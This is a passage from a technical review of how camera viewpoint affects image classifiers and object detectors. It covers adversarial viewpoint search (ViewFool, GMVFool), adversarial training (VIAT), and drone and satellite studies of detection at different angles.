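Six numbers, written together as *v*, describe the camera's viewpoint. The angle ψ turns the camera around the object through the full circle, θ rolls it by up to 30° either way, and φ tips the view up or down, with values from 20° to 160°. The other three shift the camera by up to 0.5 or 1 unit along each axis, from a starting distance of 4 units. Dong and colleagues chose these limits so that people could still recognise the object.

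### The objective: high loss over a broad range

ViewFool looks for the distribution *p*(*v*) that maximises

E[*L*(*f*(*R*(*v*)), *y*)] + λ*H*(*p*).

- *R*(*v*) is the picture that the NeRF renders from viewpoint *v*.
- *f* is the classifier and *y* is the object's correct label.
- *L* is the classification loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. It is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.
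- E is the average over viewpoints drawn from *p*.
- *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the distribution, equal to the average of −log *p*(*v*). It rises as the distribution spreads out.
- λ sets how much breadth counts compared with loss.

Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to a single point, because the average loss over a range of viewpoints can never exceed the maximum loss in that range. A small λ is enough to prevent this. Suppose one distribution covers 1° of azimuth evenly with an average loss of 5.00, and another covers 40° evenly with an average loss of 4.98. The broader one has a higher entropy by ln 40, about 3.7. At λ = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, this adds 0.037 to ViewFool's objective, more than the 0.02 difference in average loss, so the broader distribution scores higher.

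The distribution itself is simple. The program draws six numbers *u* from a bell curve with means μ and standard deviations σ, then squeezes them into the permitted ranges with

*v* = *a* tanh(*u*) + *b*,

where *b* is the middle of each range and *a* is half its width. For φ, *b* is 90° and *a* is 70°, so *u* = 0 gives 90°, *u* = 1 gives 143°, and no value of *u* can take φ past 160°. The search therefore has only 12 numbers to adjust, a mean and a standard deviation for each camera parameter.

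### Why the slope comes from samples

Every step of NeRF rendering is differentiable, so a program could in principle calculate directly how the loss changes with the camera's position. For a picture of 400 × 400 pixels, though, this takes more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. ViewFool instead renders 50 viewpoints drawn from the current distribution, runs the classifier on each and estimates the slopes from the losses alone. Leaving out the entropy term, the estimates are

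- for the mean μ: the average of *L* × σε
- for the standard deviation σ: the average of *L* × σ(ε² − 1)/2

where ε is how many standard deviations a draw lies from the mean. Take σ = 0.2 and two draws, one at ε = 1 with a loss of 3 and one at ε = −1 with a loss of 1. The estimate for μ is (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2, so the mean moves towards the worse view. A high loss far from the mean (ε² above 1) widens the distribution, while a high loss close to the mean narrows it.

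The program can calculate the entropy term's slope exactly. The formula for σ in the paper's main text subtracts this term, which would narrow the distribution. The derivation in the appendix has the opposite sign, and the reported spreads grow with λ, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

A search takes 100 rounds of 50 renders, or 5,000 in total. That is not many more than the 4,000 that Hamdi and Ghanem needed to map two angles, but the search covers six parameters. However, it finds only one failing region and does not map the rest. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a model whose internals are secret.

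### Results on 100 objects

Dong and colleagues tested 100 rigid objects from 85 ImageNet categories, including a forklift, a traffic light and a teapot. The target classifiers were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. The table gives the share of wrong labels when the camera could both rotate and shift.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
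|---|---|---|
| Pictures used to train the NeRFs | 19% | 21% |
| Random viewpoints within the limits | 54% | 48% |
| Viewpoints drawn from the learned distribution | 89% | 82% |
| Centre of the distribution, NeRF render | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the distribution, "real" image | 91% | 88% |

The "real" images in the last row are renderings of the original 3D models, not photographs, since the 100 objects were computer models from BlenderKit, an online library. In an appendix that supports this reading, Dong and colleagues explain that they cannot produce "real" images for a set of phone videos because they lack the original 3D models. The drop from 98% to 91% therefore measures errors in the NeRF copy, not the difference between a simulation and the physical world.

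Random viewpoints within these limits produced wrong labels about half the time, so failures were common even without the search. The search found a failing view for 96% of the objects with the full range of angles, and for 79% with the camera confined to 45° either side of the front, 7.5° of roll and a 35° band of φ. Shifting the camera without turning it was enough to produce a wrong label for 67% of the objects, although this includes objects that ResNet-50 would have mislabelled anyway.

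The entropy term worked roughly as intended. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 widened the spread (one standard deviation) from 4.6° to 21.6° in ψ and from 2.5° to 7.5° in φ, while the share of failing draws fell only from 92% to 89%. On the original 3D models, the share of objects mislabelled at the centre of the distribution rose from 87% to 91% for ResNet-50 and from 77% to 88% for ViT-B/16. Dong and colleagues ran the experiment only once, and the ResNet-50 increase is just four objects, so the evidence for ViT-B/16 is firmer.

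The viewpoints found for ResNet-50 also caused errors in nine other classifiers. The error rate ranged from 60% of sampled viewpoints for Swin-B, a transformer, to 90% for Mixer-B, which is built from multilayer perceptrons.

### Eight physical objects and an orange that never failed

In a separate test, Dong and colleagues used real photographs, taking 100 phone pictures of each of eight objects on white paper. They built NeRFs from them and searched for the viewpoints at which ResNet-50 did worst. Because they could not match the calculated viewpoint exactly, they filmed each object from around it and classified 100 frames per video.

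| Object | Frames with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Warplane 1 | 100% |
| Warplane 2 | 81% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| French loaf | 99% |
| Orange | 0% |

ResNet-50 labelled the school bus (presumably a toy) "harmonica" in both the render and the photographs. An orange looks much the same from every side, so it may have no viewpoint that causes misclassification. Alcorn and colleagues' footballs were also hard to misclassify.

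Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so this is closer to eight trials with seven failures than to 800 trials. Still, the wrong labels persisted as a hand-held camera moved around the target viewpoint, so the failures did not depend on exact placement, which was the original worry. ViewFool also found failing views of a chair, a second keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light in their ordinary surroundings, but the paper shows these only as example pictures.

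### ImageNet-V

On a single graphics processor, ViewFool took about 6.5 hours to train the NeRF for one object and another 4.5 hours to search for viewpoints. Dong and colleagues published a fixed test set, ImageNet-V, so that other researchers would not have to repeat this work. It contains 10,000 renders on white backgrounds, 100 of each object, with viewpoints drawn from the distributions found for ResNet-50.

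Of 40 classifiers tested on ImageNet-V, none reached 50% accuracy, though most labelled 70% to 80% of ordinary views correctly. The best, a very large transformer called ViT-H that had learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, scored 49.85%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same type. Training methods that protect classifiers against noise and blur helped little, another sign that robustness to viewpoint is separate from robustness to image quality.

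ImageNet-V is less suitable for ranking classifiers because its views are the ones on which ResNet-50 performed worst, which puts ResNet-50 and perhaps similar networks at a disadvantage. A network that is weak at other angles could still score well on ImageNet-V.

*MAPS* (2026) ran the reverse search, looking for camera and scene settings at which a classifier labels an object correctly, and its results help to show that the objects themselves are not the problem. Out of 2,618 3D objects, only five had no such setting for any of three classifiers, and those five were labeled correctly once the camera could move closer.

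### VIAT: searching for several failing regions at once

In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) turned the search into a training method. They first had to fix a weakness of ViewFool, whose single bell curve can settle on only one peak in the loss. A map of the loss over two camera angles showed several peaks. A classifier that trains on only one failing region may learn to handle that region and still fail in the others.

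Their replacement, GMVFool, uses a mixture of *K* bell curves:

*p*(*u*) = sum over *k* of ω*ₖ* × N(*u*; μ*ₖ*, σ*ₖ*²).

Each curve N has its own mean and standard deviation, and the weights ω*ₖ* add up to 1. To draw a viewpoint, the program picks a curve at random according to the weights and then draws from it. It estimates the slopes from samples, as ViewFool does. It also adjusts the weights, so unneeded curves can shrink toward zero weight or merge.

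With five curves, GMVFool caused errors in ResNet-50 about as often as ViewFool did (91.6% of draws, compared with 91.5%), but its distribution had an entropy of −0.7, compared with −10.1 for ViewFool's. Splitting one curve into five equally wide ones can add at most ln 5, or about 1.6, to the entropy, so most of the increase must come from wider curves, unless the paper calculates entropy in an unusual way.

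Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) combines this search with ordinary training in a single objective:

min over *W* of the sum over objects *i* of max over *pᵢ* of {E[*L*(*f*_*W*(*R*(*v*)), *yᵢ*)] + λ*H*(*pᵢ*)}.

The inner maximisation finds bad viewpoints for each object, and the outer minimisation adjusts the classifier's weights *W* to reduce the loss there. In practice it works as follows:

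1. Train a fast type of NeRF for each object.
2. Run GMVFool with 15 curves on every training object, using a classifier that has already learned from photographs.
3. Render new pictures from the failing regions and mix them with ImageNet photographs in a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. Train the classifier on the mixture for one pass.
5. Update the failing regions of one randomly chosen object per category, then return to step 3, for 60 passes in all.

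In half of the draws, the method uses the failing region of another object in the same category. Ruan and colleagues had noticed that different sofas, for example, had very similar maps of good and bad angles. Sharing regions also keeps the training views varied, since the learned regions tend to shrink late in training.

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, gives a search time of 3 minutes per object, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool on the same graphics processor. At 3 minutes each, the first search over 1,000 objects would take about 50 hours. The faster NeRF probably accounts for much of the time saved.

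### Gains on objects the classifier had not seen

Ruan and colleagues used 1,000 computer models of objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories. They trained on nine objects per category and tested on the tenth. The table shows the share of correct labels.

| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
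| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus renders from common angles | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus renders from random angles | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT with ViewFool's single curve | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| VIAT with the mixture | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

"Worst views" are those that GMVFool finds. VIAT raised both classifiers' accuracy on these views by more than 50 percentage points and barely changed their results on ordinary photographs. Alcorn and colleagues' retraining had helped far less on new objects. Much of the difference may be because VIAT trained on nine objects per category while they trained on one, although the classifiers and searches also differ.

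Training on random angles, without any search, produced about half of VIAT's gain for ResNet-50 and 70% of it for ViT-B/16. The more complex mixture added only about one point over the single curve on this test, but three to five points on the views that ViewFool finds.

Gains on real pictures were much smaller. On Objectron, a collection of phone videos of everyday objects, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.5 points for cameras, 3.2 for computers, 1.4 for mugs, 0.9 for chairs and 0.5 for shoes. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that deliberately varies viewpoint, object rotation and background, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Part of what the classifier learned was probably specific to rendered objects. Phone videos also contain fewer extreme angles than a worst-case search, which leaves less to gain, but that cannot explain the small improvement on chairs, since the classifier still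 got only 40% of them right.

VIAT scores higher on a larger test set, ImageNet-V+, which has 100,000 worst-case renders. A ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT labelled 75.5% of them correctly, compared with 29.4% for the best of 40 conventionally trained classifiers. But ImageNet-V+ uses the same 1,000 objects that the training data was drawn from, and the classifier had trained on about nine in ten of them. The results on held-out objects therefore better indicate how VIAT performs on new objects.

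### A guaranteed range of angles

No search can prove that a classifier has no failing viewpoint nearby. The longer VIAT paper therefore includes a method called ViewRS, which gives a statistical guarantee for an averaged version of the classifier. The program renders 1,000 views scattered randomly around a starting viewpoint and calculates a cautious lower estimate, *p*, of the share that the classifier labels correctly. The averaged prediction then cannot change for any camera movement smaller than

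*r* = *s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here *s* is the amount of scatter, set to 0.1, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If *p* is 93.3%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.5 and *r* is 0.15. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to moving 18° around the object, 7° in φ, or 3° of roll, if nothing else changes.

VIAT increased ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150, or from about 19° to 27° around the object. The share of objects with a correct guaranteed label rose from 41% to 77%. Ruan and colleagues started from an ordinary viewpoint, so the guarantee covers angles near a good view, not the whole range. The guarantee applies to NeRF renders, and an ordinary classifier looking at a single photograph does not get it.

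### Searching for a detector's worst views

The same research group then studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the 100 photographs with one, from which a generative model estimates the object's other sides. They added a penalty for unnatural-looking pictures because the search otherwise drifted towards distorted objects.

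There is less evidence for detectors. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use rendering, mentions only one detector, YOLOv3, in its passage on object poses, and only for poses that researchers had found with a classifier. Nobody appears to have published a ViewFool-style search on a detector between 2024 and 2026. Ma and colleagues' 2026 LychSim search is similar, but it targets Segment Anything, which is not a detector.

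An older study, *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2018), did search a detector directly. It placed one of 100 3D shapes in the middle of a rendered city square and ran YOLOv3 on the image. The shapes came from 12 classes, including cars, buses, bicycles and benches. Eight parameters, including camera position and lighting, described the scene.

The search begins by drawing many random settings and keeping those at which the detector scores lowest. It then trains two neural networks on this collection. One generates new settings, and the other learns to distinguish them from the collected ones. As the first network improves, its settings come to resemble those in the collection. Researchers can then draw new settings from it and count how many also make the detector fail.

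An advantage over ViewFool is that the learned distribution can take any shape, including several separate regions. However, the networks can learn only from failures that random sampling has already found, so they may miss a small blind spot. Another drawback is that the light moves as well as the camera, so a failure may not be due to the viewpoint. Hamdi and colleagues report that the method consistently found failures, but YOLOv3 is now several generations old.

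Later work on detectors has sampled car angles without searching for the worst. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) used generative image models to make street scenes with a single car at a chosen rotation and size. One version of Faster R-CNN failed when the car was turned 10° and the picture was shrunk by a factor of 4.5. The failures highlighted in the paper were specific to one detector, and two others made far fewer errors in the same conditions. For a detector called FCOS, small changes in pose and scale restored the correct result.

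In 2024, Boreiko and colleagues extended this method with generated scenes of two cars. They chose the first car's rotation and position at random and pointed the second car within 20° of the same direction or, in some scenes, the opposite direction. They made nine versions of each scene with different random details and used the median result, so that one badly generated picture could not count as a failure. ViewFool's broad distribution serves the same purpose. The camera stayed at street level, so the study did not test high elevations.

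### Rare views and fixed cameras

The views found by worst-case searches may hardly ever occur in practice. ViewFool searches for views that maximise loss, regardless of how often a camera would see them. Its worst views include objects seen from above and objects turned upside down, and few traffic cameras will record the latter. A figure such as 98% means that nearly every object has a failing view somewhere within the search limits, but it doesn't measure how many of a camera's pictures will fail.

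How often a view occurs depends on the camera's job, though. *Alt-UAV* (2026) describes drones that search for a target from a constant height. A drone that approaches a possible target ends up directly above it, where the target is out of the front camera's view and the system often misses it in the downward camera's. The overhead view is rare in photo collections, but these drones encounter it at the end of every approach.

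A moving camera can leave a bad position. *A Dataset for Developing and Benchmarking Active Vision* (2017) found that a detector was clearly more reliable from some positions around an object than from others, and that its score changed more the further the camera moved. *ERPPO* (2026) deliberately moves the camera to resolve uncertain detections, which is impossible with a camera bolted to a wall. Suppose a blind spot covers 2% of all possible positions. A hundred roving cameras would each miss the object about 2% of the time. The average would be the same for a hundred fixed cameras, each aimed at one spot, but about two of them would miss the object every time.

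This reply is strongest when the objects stay still too. The lamp-post camera that looks down on a car at 60° would view the same car 15 metres down the road at an elevation of about 21°, an easy angle for YOLOv3 in Liang and colleagues' test. The elevation rises to 60°, where the detector did far worse, only as the car passes the post. At 50 km/h, the car covers those 15 metres in about a second, and a system that follows objects from frame to frame could bridge the gap. But a car parked beside the post stays at 60° for as long as it is there.

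## 2019 to 2026: measurements from drones and satellites

Ordinary photographs don't record the angle between the camera and the object, but drones and satellites log the camera's position and tilt with every image. Researchers can therefore compare detection scores across angles using real images instead of rendered ones. Since 2019, they have done so for buildings, vehicles, people and animals.

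### One city from 27 angles

Satellite datasets have the opposite bias to COCO. Almost all their images were taken looking straight down, so slanted views are rare. But slanted views are common after a disaster, when rescuers need the first available image. The first public, cloud-free, high-resolution image of San Juan after Hurricane Maria was taken 51.9° off nadir (straight down).

*SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of viewing angle using 27 images of the same 665 square kilometres in and around Atlanta. A satellite took them all during one five-minute pass in December 2009, so the weather and the sun's position barely changed. The angles, measured from vertical, range from −32.5° (looking south) to 54° (looking north), and the closest to vertical is 7.8°. Experts outlined 126,747 buildings on the 7.8° image, and the dataset uses the same outlines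 for all 27 images.

The table gives results for two detectors, Mask R-CNN and YOLT (a version of YOLO for satellite images), and for TernausNet, a segmentation model that marks the pixels belonging to buildings. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a building counts as found if the overlap exceeds 50%. All three models trained on every angle.

| Model | Up to 25° off nadir | 25° to 40° | 40° and more |
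|---|---|---|---|
| YOLT (detector) | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Mask R-CNN (detector) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| TernausNet (segmentation) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Slanted images are also coarser. A pixel covers 0.46 metres of ground at 7.8° and 1.67 metres at 54°. Weir and colleagues therefore reduced every image to 1.67 metres per pixel and retrained TernausNet. Its scores were 0.59, 0.41 and 0.22, almost the same as before, so resolution explains very little of its decline. They did not report the same test for the detectors.

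The labels probably explain more. Each outline marks where a building stands on the ground, but in a slanted image the roof appears shifted from its base by the building's height times the tangent of the viewing angle. For a house 6 metres tall and 12.5 metres wide, seen from 50° off vertical, the shift is about 7 metres, so a box drawn exactly around the roof overlaps the labelled outline by only 27%. Beyond about 35°, the overlap for this house falls below half and the box counts as wrong. Most buildings in the dataset are narrower, which makes the problem worse. A model can learn to correct for the shift, but some of its errors on slanted images will be buildings it detected but put in the wrong place.

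The direction of view also matters. South-looking images show the shaded sides of buildings, and TernausNet did particularly badly on them when trained only on north-looking images taken 25° to 40° off nadir. But shade cannot explain the low scores beyond 40°, because all of those images were taken facing north.

### Angles left out of training

Weir and colleagues also trained TernausNet on one band of angles at a time.

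| Tested at | Trained on all angles | Trained up to 25° | Trained at 25° to 40° | Trained at 40° and more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 25° to 40° | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 40° and more | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The model trained on near-vertical images scored 0.59 on similar images and 0.04 on the most slanted ones. Training on the most slanted images raised the score on those images to 0.27. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the drop, and the rest remained even after the model had trained on those angles. Unfamiliarity also lowered scores on near-vertical images, which are the easiest for a model trained on them. A model trained only on the most slanted images scored 0.13 on near-vertical ones.

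Weir and colleagues report a generalisation score for the detectors. They divide a model's F1 on an angle band it was not trained on by the F1 of the same kind of model trained on that band, then average over the bands left out of training. For TernausNet trained near vertical, this is (0.32/0.44 + 0.04/0.27)/2, or about 0.44. YOLT scored 0.57 and Mask R-CNN 0.64 after the same training. Mask R-CNN looks more robust on this measure partly because its F1 had less room to fall, since it was only 0.07 at 40° or more even after training on all angles.

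### Drones that record their height and tilt

A drone can photograph a scene from any angle between level and straight down. In 2021, public drone datasets labelled this angle only roughly, if at all, with terms such as "bird's-eye view". For *Diminishing Domain Bias by Leveraging Domain Labels in Object Detection on UAVs*, Kiefer, Messmer and Zell (2021) recorded PeopleOnGrass, a dataset with more precise angle labels. It has 2,900 images containing 13,713 labelled people, taken at camera angles from 0° (level) to 90° (straight down) and altitudes from 4 to 103 metres. The grass setting avoids many of the distractions of a city street.

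PeopleOnGrass would suit a viewpoint map well, but Kiefer and colleagues broke down their results on it only by altitude. Their small detector, EfficientDet-D0, had an AP50 of 82.0. They then gave it six versions of its final layers, one for each altitude band, and chose among them using the drone's altitude reading, which raised the AP50 to 87.9.

Kiefer and colleagues compared camera angles on two older datasets, VisDrone and UAVDT. The table shows the AP50 of a Faster R-CNN detector on VisDrone. They estimated the angle ranges by looking at the pictures.

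| View | Below 30 m | 30 to 80 m | 80 to 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's-eye (about 70° to 90°) | 84.6 | 42.5 | 35.6 |
| Slanted (below about 70°) | 49.1 | 50.0 | 41.2 |

Over all altitudes, the detector scored 38.0 on bird's-eye images and 49.0 on slanted ones. Below 30 metres it scored higher on bird's-eye images, but that score of 84.6 probably comes from few objects, since it barely raises the overall bird's-eye score. On UAVDT, which contains only vehicles, another Faster R-CNN scored 28.9 on bird's-eye images and 59.1 on slanted ones, with a stricter overlap threshold of 70%.

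Both training sets contained fewer objects seen from a bird's-eye view, which may be why scores were lower for that view. Giving each view its own final layers raised the score on UAVDT by 4.7 points for bird's-eye images and 1.3 points for slanted ones.

### Archangel: circling people at set heights and distances

For *Archangel*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2023) planned the camera angles in advance, whereas most drone footage contains whatever angles the pilot happened to fly. Their drone flew 52 circles around a group of people who stood, knelt or lay face down. The heights ranged from 15 to 50 metres and the radii from 20 to 50 metres, both in 5-metre steps. Between flights, the team changed the camera's tilt to 22.5°, 45° or 67.5° below level to keep the people in the picture.

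The tangent of the camera's elevation angle is its height divided by the circle's radius. The camera looks down at people at 17° from the lowest, widest circle and at 68° from the highest, tightest one.

Shen and colleagues tested three sizes of YOLOv5, a detector trained on COCO, on about 4,100 frames of this footage. Larger versions did better in every pose. On the grid of heights and radii, the smallest version, YOLOv5n6, did fairly well at low altitudes but failed at high ones.

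All three versions found standing people far more easily than people lying down. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, citing a count that 84.53% of the people in COCO are standing. Geometry alone would not predict the result, because a camera high above a person lying face down sees the person's back, much as a camera at head height sees the back of someone standing and facing away. The overhead view shows a familiar side of the body, but in an unfamiliar orientation and against unfamiliar ground. This is a serious weakness for search and rescue, since the people who most need finding may be lying on the ground.

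### About 700 extra training images

For training, Archangel also includes drone footage of mannequins in the same three poses and 4.4 million synthetic images of people in a desert, seen from heights and radii of 5 to 80 metres. Shen and colleagues retrained the YOLOv5 models on samples of both sets and tested them again on the real people.

The smallest model gained about 30 points of AP50 from 2% of the mannequin frames plus an equal number of synthetic images, or about 360 of each by the paper's proportions. Models trained on too many mannequin frames got worse at finding real people, apparently because they had learned details specific to that footage. For the two larger models, combining many synthetic images with few real frames lowered the scores for standing and kneeling people. Using equal numbers of each removed most of that drop.

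After training on the small mannequin sample alone, YOLOv5n6 found more people from high altitudes and wide circles but fewer at close range, a loss that an average over the grid could have hidden. Shen and colleagues suspect that the small bounding boxes in the mannequin footage had biased the model towards tiny objects. Adding the synthetic images, which cover a wider range of positions, prevented this loss. Detection remained weakest at the highest and widest circles, where kneeling people were hardly easier to find than before.

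To test whether the poses in the training set mattered, the researchers removed one pose at a time from the synthetic images. Accuracy on people lying down fell drastically when they removed the lying figures. Accuracy on standing and kneeling people changed little whichever pose they removed, presumably because COCO already contains many upright people.

### Looking straight down or at a slant

Detectors did worse on overhead views than on slanted ones in VisDrone and UAVDT, but better in CODrone, the drone dataset in *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise*. CODrone has 10,004 images from five cities, showing 12 kinds of object, including cars, people and boats. The camera pointed either straight down or 30° below horizontal, at three heights. The table gives the average AP50 of the 22 detectors tested, all trained on CODrone.

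| Height | Camera 30° below level | Camera straight down |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| 60 m | 38.8 | 45.7 |
| 100 m | 32.6 | 44.3 |

The straight-down view gave better results than the slanted view in 64 of the 66 comparisons, and in the other two the difference was less than half a point. The paper concludes that performance generally falls with altitude, but in these averages it falls only for the slanted view.

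Distance contributes to the gap. From 100 metres up, an object at the centre of the picture is 100 metres away if the camera points straight down, but 200 metres away if it points 30° below level. It is fairer to compare the slanted view from 30 metres up with the vertical view from 60 metres, because the central object is then 60 metres away in both. The vertical view still scores higher, at 45.7 to 39.1. The two views also differ in other ways, because a slanted picture takes in objects far beyond its centre, and near objects hide more of those behind them. CODrone also uses boxes that rotate to fit each object, and the right rotation is harder to define in a slanted view.

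Each camera angle makes up about half of CODrone's images, so neither was rare in training. The detectors still performed better on the overhead view.

### Trained at ground level, tested from above

Detectors trained mostly on ground-level photographs do badly on overhead images. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects the user names, without any extra training on aerial images. The test set, LAE-80C, has 3,592 satellite and aerial images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. The best detector, OWLv2, had an F1 score of 27.6%. It found about a quarter of the objects, and 69% of its boxes were false.

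Tsourveloudis mainly blames confusion between overlapping labels, such as "vehicle" and "small car". The detector Grounding DINO had an F1 score of 0.5% when it had to consider all 80 labels, and 7.4% when it was given only the labels of objects that were in each picture. Even then, it missed 96% of the objects, so confusion between labels cannot be the main reason for the misses. Adding "aerial view of" to each label did not help.

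This test mixes the effect of angle with that of size, since many of the objects are also tiny. The same problem affects the figures in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ten years of research. The survey reports that the AP50 of the detector Cascade R-CNN was 50% lower on VisDrone than on ground-level photographs, and that Faster R-CNN lost 30% on TinyPersons, where some people are as little as 2 pixels in size.

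These results suggest that which angles are unusual for a detector depends largely on its training data. A detector does well on overhead views if it was trained on many of them, and badly if it was trained on street photographs. But some angles stay harder even with training, such as the slanted view in CODrone, which made up half the training images, and the most slanted satellite views in Atlanta.

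### Training from above and from below

*MOO* (Grolleau, Chaouch and colleagues, 2026) tested which camera angles carry over best to the others when training data can cover only some of them. The study concerns re-identification of cattle, which means recognising the same individual in different pictures, rather than detection. It used 1,000 virtual cows, identical except for their coat patterns, rendered from 16 azimuths and eight elevations between −20° and 85°. The distance, scale and lighting stayed the same, and there was no background.

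Each of the eight models was trained at a different elevation, tested at all eight, and did best at its own. Models trained at high elevations did better on low views than models trained at low elevations did on high views. A single model trained on all eight elevations performed more evenly across the range, but at each elevation it did worse than the model trained only there.

The asymmetry is less obvious in a second experiment, which divided the views at 30°. Its scores are out of 100 and rise when the model ranks pictures of the right cow first. A model trained only on the higher views scored 11.0 on the lower ones, and a model trained only on the lower views scored 16.5 on the higher ones. These scores seem to reverse the asymmetry because the lower views are much harder, with a best score of 42.2, compared with 99.6 for the higher views. As a share of the best score on the views it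 was tested on, the model trained on higher views scored 26% and the one trained on lower views scored 17%.

Grolleau and colleagues attribute the good results from above to a high camera capturing both of a cow's flanks, while a low one captures only one. This reason applies to matching coat patterns but may not apply to detecting cows. In the satellite results, neither training angle was consistently better. Mask R-CNN's generalisation score was higher after training on the most slanted images (0.76) than after training on near-vertical ones (0.64), whereas YOLT's was lower (0.44 against 0.57).

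### Separating the angle from distance and size

When a drone climbs while circling at a fixed radius, its elevation angle and its distance from the people both increase, so Archangel's results mix the effects of the two. Some pairs of circles in the grid lie at almost the same distance, and comparing them could separate these effects. At a height of 15 metres and a radius of 50 metres, the drone is 52 metres from the people and sees them from an elevation of 17°. At a height of 50 metres and a radius of 20 metres, it is 54 metres away and sees them from 68°. Shen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

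At equal distance, a standing person looks shorter from a higher angle, because their apparent height is multiplied by the cosine of the camera's elevation angle. Ignoring the thickness of the body, someone 1.75 metres tall looks about 1.67 metres tall from 17° and 0.65 metres tall from 68°. Part of the "size effect" for standing people is therefore an effect of the angle, and enlarging the overhead person to the same height in pixels removes some of the real effect of an overhead view.

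Object size affects accuracy even when the camera angle is constant. *TDBench* (2025) reports that, in a simulated test of vision-language models with the camera pointing straight down, accuracy peaked at a camera height of 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 metres for cars, and 15 metres for trucks and buses.

Drone footage of African wildlife also suggests that detection is more closely related to an animal's size in the image than to the camera's angle. *WildBox* (Shukla, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of animals that a detector found with the records of 13 drone flights, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when there is no tendency either way. The share found had a correlation of 0.69 with the animals' size in pixels but only 0.08 with the camera's tilt, although the tilt ranged from almost level to almost straight down.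 The share was lower in denser herds (a correlation of −0.59), where animals hide one another.

This near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against an effect of angle than it looks. It comes from only thirteen flights, and the species filmed differed between flights. The correlation could also be near zero if the detector did best at moderate tilts and worse at both extremes. The detector had trained on similar drone footage, so all of the angles may have been familiar to it. The count included boxes of any confidence, so, like AP, it could miss a sharp drop in confidence.

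The studies differ widely in what they kept constant while the angle changed.

| Study | Task | Distance | Size in the picture | Surroundings and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weir and colleagues (SpaceNet MVOI) | Finding buildings | Varied | Equal ground resolution in one control | Same ground, but trees and towers hid different things at different angles |
| Kiefer and colleagues (VisDrone) | Detection | Rough altitude bands | Varied | Varied |
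| Shen and colleagues (Archangel) | Detecting people | Set in advance, but changed with the angle | Varied | Planned flights around a chosen group |
| *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (CODrone) | Detection | Three set heights | Varied | Varied |
| Shukla and colleagues (WildBox) | Detecting animals | Altitude recorded, not fixed | Recorded, not fixed | Herd density recorded, not fixed |
| Grolleau and colleagues (MOO) | Re-identifying cattle | Fixed | Same scale | No background or other objects |

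Only the cattle study held every factor in the table constant, and it used rendered animals and a different task. Ground cover is the hardest of these factors to control outdoors, because the background changes with the camera's elevation. It can also affect performance greatly. For example, TernausNet, trained on images of Atlanta, hardly worked at all on other cities.

*SkyScenes* (Khose, Pal and colleagues, 2023) offers a compromise by rendering the same simulated city streets, with every car and pedestrian in the same place, from three heights and at four camera tilts. The paper tested segmentation models, but its dataset also labels individual objects, so the images could be used to test detectors too. Those tests would still have to correct for distance, since tilting a camera at a fixed height moves the centre of the picture further away, as it did on CODrone.

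## Why some angles fail, and whether larger models have fixed it

The drone and satellite results could be explained in two ways. The detector's training data may contain few pictures from the failing angle, or the view from that angle may hide whatever identifies the object. More training pictures can fix only the first problem, because in the second the camera never recorded the information needed. Researchers can tell the two apart by training on the failing angle to see whether the failures stop, or by checking whether people recognise the object in the same picture. Most of the evidence again comes from models other than detectors.

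### Angles missing from the training data

Overhead views are rare even in drone footage. *TDBench* found only 595 usable top-down images among 8,629 from VisDrone. Still, a network trained without overhead pictures of cars might recognize them from above if it has learned what cars look like from other angles and what other objects look like from above.

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of transfer in classifiers. Its images form a grid, with a row for each kind of object and a column for each range of azimuths. One dataset has realistic renders of five car models in five azimuth ranges of 18° each. Another has photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, at six azimuths.

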